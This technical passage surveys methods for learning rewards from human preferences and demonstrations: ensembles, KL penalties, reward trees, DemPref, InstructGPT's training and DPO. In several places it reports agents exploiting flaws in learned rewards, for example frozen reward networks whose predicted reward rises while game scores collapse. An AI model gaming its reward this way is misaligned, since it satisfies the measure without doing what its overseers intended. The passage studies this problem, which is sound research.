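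Hwang and colleagues asked for a reason along with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method separates the part of a clip's representation that matches the reason from the rest, and trains the reward to fit the choice using the matching part. With 1,000 comparisons, accuracy after the colour swap rose from 54 to 82 per cent, and with 2,000 it reached 91 per cent. Extra comparisons barely helped the other methods they tested. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 78 per cent. A program supplied these reasons, though, and people may give vague ones or leave out what decided their choice.

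### Ensembles and pessimism

Several reward networks may fit the rankings equally well but give different returns for unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose one network in the apple example counts only apples, another counts only load, and a third adds half of each. They give the stones returns of 0, 10 and 5, while all three give four apples a return of 4. The average for the stones is 5, so a robot that maximises the average still fetches stones. A pessimistic robot uses the lowest estimate, which is 0 for the stones, and brings apples.

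*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models for a language model: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model was used to judge the results. In best-of-n sampling, the two pessimistic methods, the lowest score and the penalised average, prevented over-optimisation for n up to 12,500, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. The plain average failed when the labels contained errors. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it without a small KL penalty.

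Pessimism fails when all the networks make the same mistake. If the three networks give load weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with the rest on apples, their lowest estimate for the stones is 5, which still beats four apples. Coste's five models could easily share an error, because they had the same training data and pretrained network, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Pessimism can also penalise good behaviour because it is unfamiliar, as when Bayesian REX gave its worst lower bound to its best Breakout policy.

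### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

A KL penalty can be applied without knowing where the reward is wrong. In Coste's experiments with noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 stopped over-optimisation of a single reward model but noticeably reduced performance. With a pessimistic ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

The weight is hard to choose. In the apple example, a weight of 0.5 works well, but at 0.2 the robot fetches stones on 60 per cent of its trips. The programmer can find the best value only by measuring true returns, which usually means asking judges again.

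Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robots, and it made the results worse. They estimated the divergence with a classifier trained to tell the training data from the policy's behaviour. They never updated the classifier, so the agent could exploit its errors as well as those of the reward. In a language model, the programmer can calculate the penalty without a classifier, from the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each answer. Staying close to the starting policy would also be much less useful for a robot that starts with random movement than for a language model that already writes fluently.

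### Reward trees

Another remedy is to make the reward readable, so that a person can find errors before training a policy on it. A reward tree sorts each step by a series of questions, such as "Is the altitude below 50?", and gives every step that reaches the same end point, or leaf, the same reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced a way to learn such trees from preferences. *Reward Learning with Trees* refines it into four steps:

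1. Use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a return for each whole trajectory.
2. Divide each return by the trajectory's length, and give each leaf the average of these values over the steps that fall in it.
3. Add the question that most reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs, and repeat.
4. Remove questions that contribute too little.

For example, suppose a leaf contains three steps from a trajectory that averages 0.5 per step and one step from a trajectory that averages −1. The leaf's reward is (3 × 0.5 − 1)/4 = 0.125. So a leaf can get a high reward because good trajectories happen to pass through it, which is another way for a false clue to enter the reward.

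Trees of about 20 leaves were tested on three simulated aircraft tasks with 1,000 computed preferences. The loss was the drop in performance from using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the drop from flying at random. The typical loss was 12, 4 and 5 per cent for trees, and 0, −3 and 1 per cent for neural networks.

They then examined a tree with 17 leaves for a task in which one jet follows another. The tree correctly gave a low reward below the minimum altitude, but it had not learned the ideal following distance and it used some features missing from the true reward. One leaf gave a high reward even though the jets were far apart. They traced this to a single step in an otherwise good trajectory. Tracing it would be very hard with a neural network.

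Kalra and Brown extended trees to images and found errors in the learned rewards for two Atari games before training any policy. Their Breakout tree rewarded screens with missing bricks, and they found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, the tree gave a low reward to the yellow flash that follows a hit on an enemy, probably because a similar flash appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the reward from T-REX's neural network behaved the same way, but Kalra and Brown could discover that only by training them.

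Complex tasks involve a trade-off between how readable a tree is and how well it performs. Deeper trees are harder to understand, and on Atari the most successful trees averaged the rewards of all their leaves, so nobody could trace a reward to one short series of questions. Even these trees had typical scores of 29 in Breakout and 95 in Beam Rider, compared with 49 and 255 for T-REX. Reading a tree also helps to fix a bad reward only if the reader recognises the error and then corrects it. For example, someone who is thinking only of apples may see nothing wrong with a rule that rewards a heavy basket.

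### Does learning from behaviour avoid the problem?

Behavioural cloning copies actions rather than optimising a reward, so it has no reward errors to exploit. However, it can rely on features that did not cause the demonstrator's actions. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made imitators perform worse when they received more information.

Maximum entropy and other feature-matching methods learn a reward by repeatedly comparing the robot's behaviour with the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator always brings four apples. If the robot starts to fetch stones, it carries a heavier load and fewer apples than she does, so the algorithm lowers the reward for load and raises the reward for apples. Preference-based methods with a fixed ranking don't make this correction.

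The protection lasts only while the matching continues. In a garden without stones, apples and load are always equal, so maximum entropy gives them the same weight if both weights start at zero, which again produces a half-and-half reward. If the programmer takes this reward to a garden with stones and trains a new robot on it without further demonstrations, the robot will fetch stones.

Matching also limits what the robot can achieve. Hwang and colleagues found that policies trained on their learned rewards consistently did better than behavioural cloning on recordings of mixed quality, because cloning copied the poor behaviour too. Even with a good demonstrator, a feature-matching algorithm treats exceeding her feature counts as an error. If eight apples were within reach in the garden, it would still train the robot to match her average of four.

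## How are demonstrations and rankings used together?

Most methods that combine demonstrations and rankings use demonstrations to get the agent to behave reasonably, then use comparisons of its own attempts to determine how it should improve. For example, the robot can learn where the trees are from a demonstrator who always brings four apples, then learn from a judge that five apples are better than four.

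Demonstrations and rankings make up for each other's weaknesses. With rankings alone, an agent that starts with random movements may never do anything worth preferring. Comparisons also convey little information, which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Demonstrations contain more information, but it may be wrong. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that robot arms are hard to steer by remote control. They also cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they did themselves.

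### Atari with a head start

Ibarz and colleagues added recordings of an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game, to Christiano's method. Training has three stages:

1. The agent learns to imitate the expert.
2. It plays the game, a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from this play, and the program fits a reward network to the answers.
3. The agent practises with the learned reward while the judge compares new clips, less and less often.

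The recordings stay in use throughout. The agent estimates the value of each action, and an extra loss keeps the estimate for the expert's action above those for the alternatives by a fixed margin in every recorded situation. In one version, the program also made 1,000 extra comparisons without a judge by pairing each clip from stage 2 with a random clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

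The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at 750 an hour, and the reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true game score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

Demonstrations helped most in games that require long exploration. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and the shortest schedule did better than agents with the full schedule and no demonstrations. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the agents could easily outplay the expert, but the extra loss kept their play close to the expert's.

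The table gives average scores for the full schedule with automatic labels. The agent in the last column had the same recordings but received the true reward at every step, whereas the judge's comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the other agent's play.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
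| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Trained on the learned reward, the agent beat the expert's average score in three games but fell far short of it in most of the others. It did worst in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface with the divers it rescues. The agent stayed underwater and shot at enemies. Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons. They had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a penalty, which was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time. The comparisons also didn't show how much more a rescue was worth than a shot, because a judge gives the same answer when choosing 100 points over 10 as when choosing 11 over 10.

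Human judges did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. These results come from a single run per game. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were mistakes, which seriously harmed results only in Montezuma's Revenge. The judge there also penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Judges often preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this tended to make it repeat the same behaviour. In these games, a demonstration of the whole route guided exploration better than approval of single steps along it.

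Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge stops comparing clips. They took the reward network from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a finished reward to learn from, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It exploited loopholes in the reward, so its predicted reward rose while its score collapsed. When judges kept comparing clips during training, such drops were only temporary. The frozen networks came from runs that included demonstrations, so starting with demonstrations did not make the reward safe to optimise without further feedback.

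### One demonstration as a prior

Nobody can watch a physical robot arm practise for 50 million steps. Palan and colleagues therefore chose a simpler reward, a weighted sum of a few given features, and kept a probability for every possible set of weights w. Their method, DemPref, starts with all weights equally likely and updates them first on the demonstration ξ_D and then on each answer:

$$b_0(w) \propto e^{R_w(\xi_D)/\sigma_D}, \qquad b_1(w) \propto b_0(w)\,\frac{e^{R_w(\xi_1)}}{e^{R_w(\xi_1)} + e^{R_w(\xi_2)}}$$

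R_w is the return under weights w, σ_D is the noise in the demonstration, and ξ₁ is the trajectory the person preferred to ξ₂.

Suppose the garden robot considers three rewards. The first is the original. The second swaps the values of path and mud, so the best route is the muddy one to the door. The third changes the start's value to 2 and the door's to −1, so the best route is to the path and back. A clumsy driver demonstrates A → C → D, and σ_D is 2. She then says she prefers A → B → D to A → C → D.

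| Reward | After the demonstration | After the answer as well | After the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Path and mud swapped | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Door and start swapped | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The demonstration wrongly favours mud but shows that she wants to reach the door. Her answer corrects the first inference but provides no information about the second, so two rewards would be tied without the demonstration. The result depends on σ_D. If the robot trusted her driving more and set σ_D to 1, the original reward and the muddy one would still be tied after her answer.

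The first formula also avoids planning by leaving out maximum entropy's denominator, the sum over all possible trajectories. This is harmless here because all three rewards assign the same four returns, only to different routes, but it can be misleading in other cases. For example, if every drive used the same amount of battery, the formula would still count the demonstration as evidence that the driver likes using battery.

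In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions recovered the reward as accurately as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. On the reaching task, three demonstrations were worse than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations' lower quality.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for each). The robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to avoid the block too strongly and, in one test, the block stood closer than in training.

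People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate. The study is evidence that adding questions to demonstrations helps. It had no group that answered questions without giving a demonstration, so the evidence that adding a demonstration to questions helps comes from the simulations.

### Questions a person can answer

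One participant also found the questions hard to understand. Palan's method looks for questions whose answers it can't predict. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that two identical trajectories make an ideal question by this standard, even though the answer is unpredictable only because the person would be guessing.

Their remedy is to subtract the person's own uncertainty:

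$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

H measures uncertainty in bits. For two identical trajectories, both terms equal 1 and the gain is 0. If half the plausible rewards clearly favour one trajectory and half the other, the first term is still 1 but the second is close to 0, so the gain is nearly 1 bit. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found these questions significantly easier. The robot can also stop asking when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the person's effort.

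Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but if it comes first, the robot can use it to choose better questions. The argument is sound for one question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning the next, and choosing the best question at each step doesn't always produce the best series.

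### Ranked answers in language models

Christiano's method reached language models in nearly the same form as the Atari version with demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continues a text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

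1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This set contained about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from the models, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. On another 31,000 prompts, reinforcement learning trained the model from step 1 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

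*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the usual objective for the last step, which has the same form as the apple robot's: the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. Here π_ref is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the demonstrations provide both the starting point and the behaviour that the penalty keeps the model close to.

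Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, but that figure combines the effects of demonstrations and rankings. They preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on the demonstrations 73 per cent of the time, which is a better measure of what the rankings added. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as alignment with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

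InstructGPT had less protection against loopholes than the Atari agents. The researchers could have repeated steps 2 and 3 with fresh comparisons, but most of the answers contractors ranked came from models trained only on demonstrations.

Human rankings now share this role with other sources of reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe developers who have a language model produce extra comparisons for qualities such as harmlessness, while people supply only written criteria. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer or run the code, so no one has to judge it. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1 model of January 2025 largely on such checks, but kept learned reward models for general requests. Rankings remain useful where quality is a matter of judgment, such as whether a correct proof is also readable. InstructGPT's figures don't show how much of that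 judgment still comes from people.

### A reward inside the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the demonstrations and the comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula that also gave the apple robot's best policies. For a prompt x and an answer y, it becomes

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

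Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But we can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that pair is

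$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2))}}, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. Pairs that the policy has in the wrong order get more weight in the update. A pair's weight is 0.12 if the implied reward gap is 2 in the right direction and 0.88 if it is 2 in the wrong direction.

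Suppose the garden robot has only two options, the clean and muddy routes to the door, with true returns of 3 and 1. The reference policy takes each half the time, β is 0.5, and the judge picks the clean route 88 per cent of the time. Fitting DPO to her answers gives a policy that takes the clean route 98 per cent of the time. The implied reward is 0.5 × log(0.98/0.5), or about 0.34, for the clean route and −1.66 for the muddy one. Both are 2.66 below the true returns, but the difference between them is still 2, which is correct.

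In this sense, DPO recovers a reward. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that, under mild assumptions, the policy can represent one reward from every class of equivalent rewards. This is enough to choose between answers to the same prompt, but not to tell whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another, which is why the implied rewards in the engine example gave the wrong benefit for low mileage. The implied reward is also defined only relative to π_ref and β. If we keep the trained policy but double β, every implied reward doubles.

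Rawat and Rust's extreme case uses the logarithm of a demonstrator's action probabilities as her reward, which has almost the same form as DPO's reward. But her reward only records her behaviour, while DPO's also reflects people's choices between answers, because those choices determined how far the policy moved from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the standard method at controlling sentiment, summarising text and producing dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler and more stable to train. In its basic form, though, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so no judge rates the new answers that the model becomes more likely to give.

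### Inverse Preference Learning

DPO treats a whole answer as one action. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, do something similar for robots, which act step by step. Their substitution uses the action value Q:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The reward for a step is the value of taking it minus the value of where it leads. In the garden, turning right at A has a value of 3 under the best policy, and standing at B has a value of 2, so the reward for entering the path is 1. For a fixed policy and discount factor, every Q corresponds to exactly one reward. The algorithm can therefore substitute this difference for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and alternate between fitting Q directly to the preferences and improving the policy.

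Because the clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the fit, but it does change Q, which can keep growing. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalising the squares of the implied rewards. Without the penalty, the score on one hopping task fell from 74 to 10. They prove that if the penalised fit has a unique solution and the underlying learning algorithm converges, the method reaches the best policy for the reward that explicit fitting with the same penalty would find. The method therefore recovers a reward for each step, though which of the fitting rewards it recovers depends on the penalty.

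The researchers tested the method on eight sets of robot recordings with human preferences. Compared with their own version of the usual two-stage method, its average score was higher on two sets, within 5 per cent on four, and clearly lower on two. It used about a fifth fewer parameters, and its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. But the implied reward and the policy change together, which sometimes made training unstable.

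### Combining the data in other ways

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises methods that imitate demonstrations first and use preferences later, because the separate stages make training more complicated. An earlier alternative trained one reward to favour both behaviour that resembled the demonstrations and behaviour that people preferred. The paper warns that these two aims can conflict. They would conflict in Enduro, where the agent can improve only by behaving differently from the expert.

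A person who takes over from a robot halfway through a task provides a demonstration and a ranking at once. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each correction into preferences by ranking the corrected behaviour above the robot behaviour it replaced, which captures how the person wants the task done. The method also ranks moments before the takeover against each other, since its timing suggests when the robot's behaviour was getting worse. The person never made these earlier comparisons explicitly, so the researchers test several hypotheses about how to construct them.

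The usual order can also be reversed. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first uses comparisons to learn a separate reward for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, defining what that value means in a particular setting. It then uses demonstrations to learn how much weight each agent gives to each value, assuming that the agent maximises a weighted sum of these rewards.

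In the paper's example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway although it is slower. If we know the scores but not her weights, we can infer from her choice that she weights efficiency at most 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. More choices on other routes would narrow the range.

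Comparisons suit the first task because a value's meaning has to cover bad options as well as good ones, and optimal demonstrations don't rank the bad ones. Demonstrations suit the second task because only a few weights remain to be learned, and an agent's everyday choices show how it trades one value against another.

This division depends on two strong assumptions. Everyone must agree on what each value means and differ only in the weights. Each comparison must also include how much better one trajectory is, as an exact Bradley-Terry probability, because the weighted sum needs the sizes of the differences. Where these probabilities aren't available, the paper suggests estimating them from people's ratings of each trajectory. But people use rating scales differently, so this brings back the variation that Sugiyama and colleagues had tried to remove.
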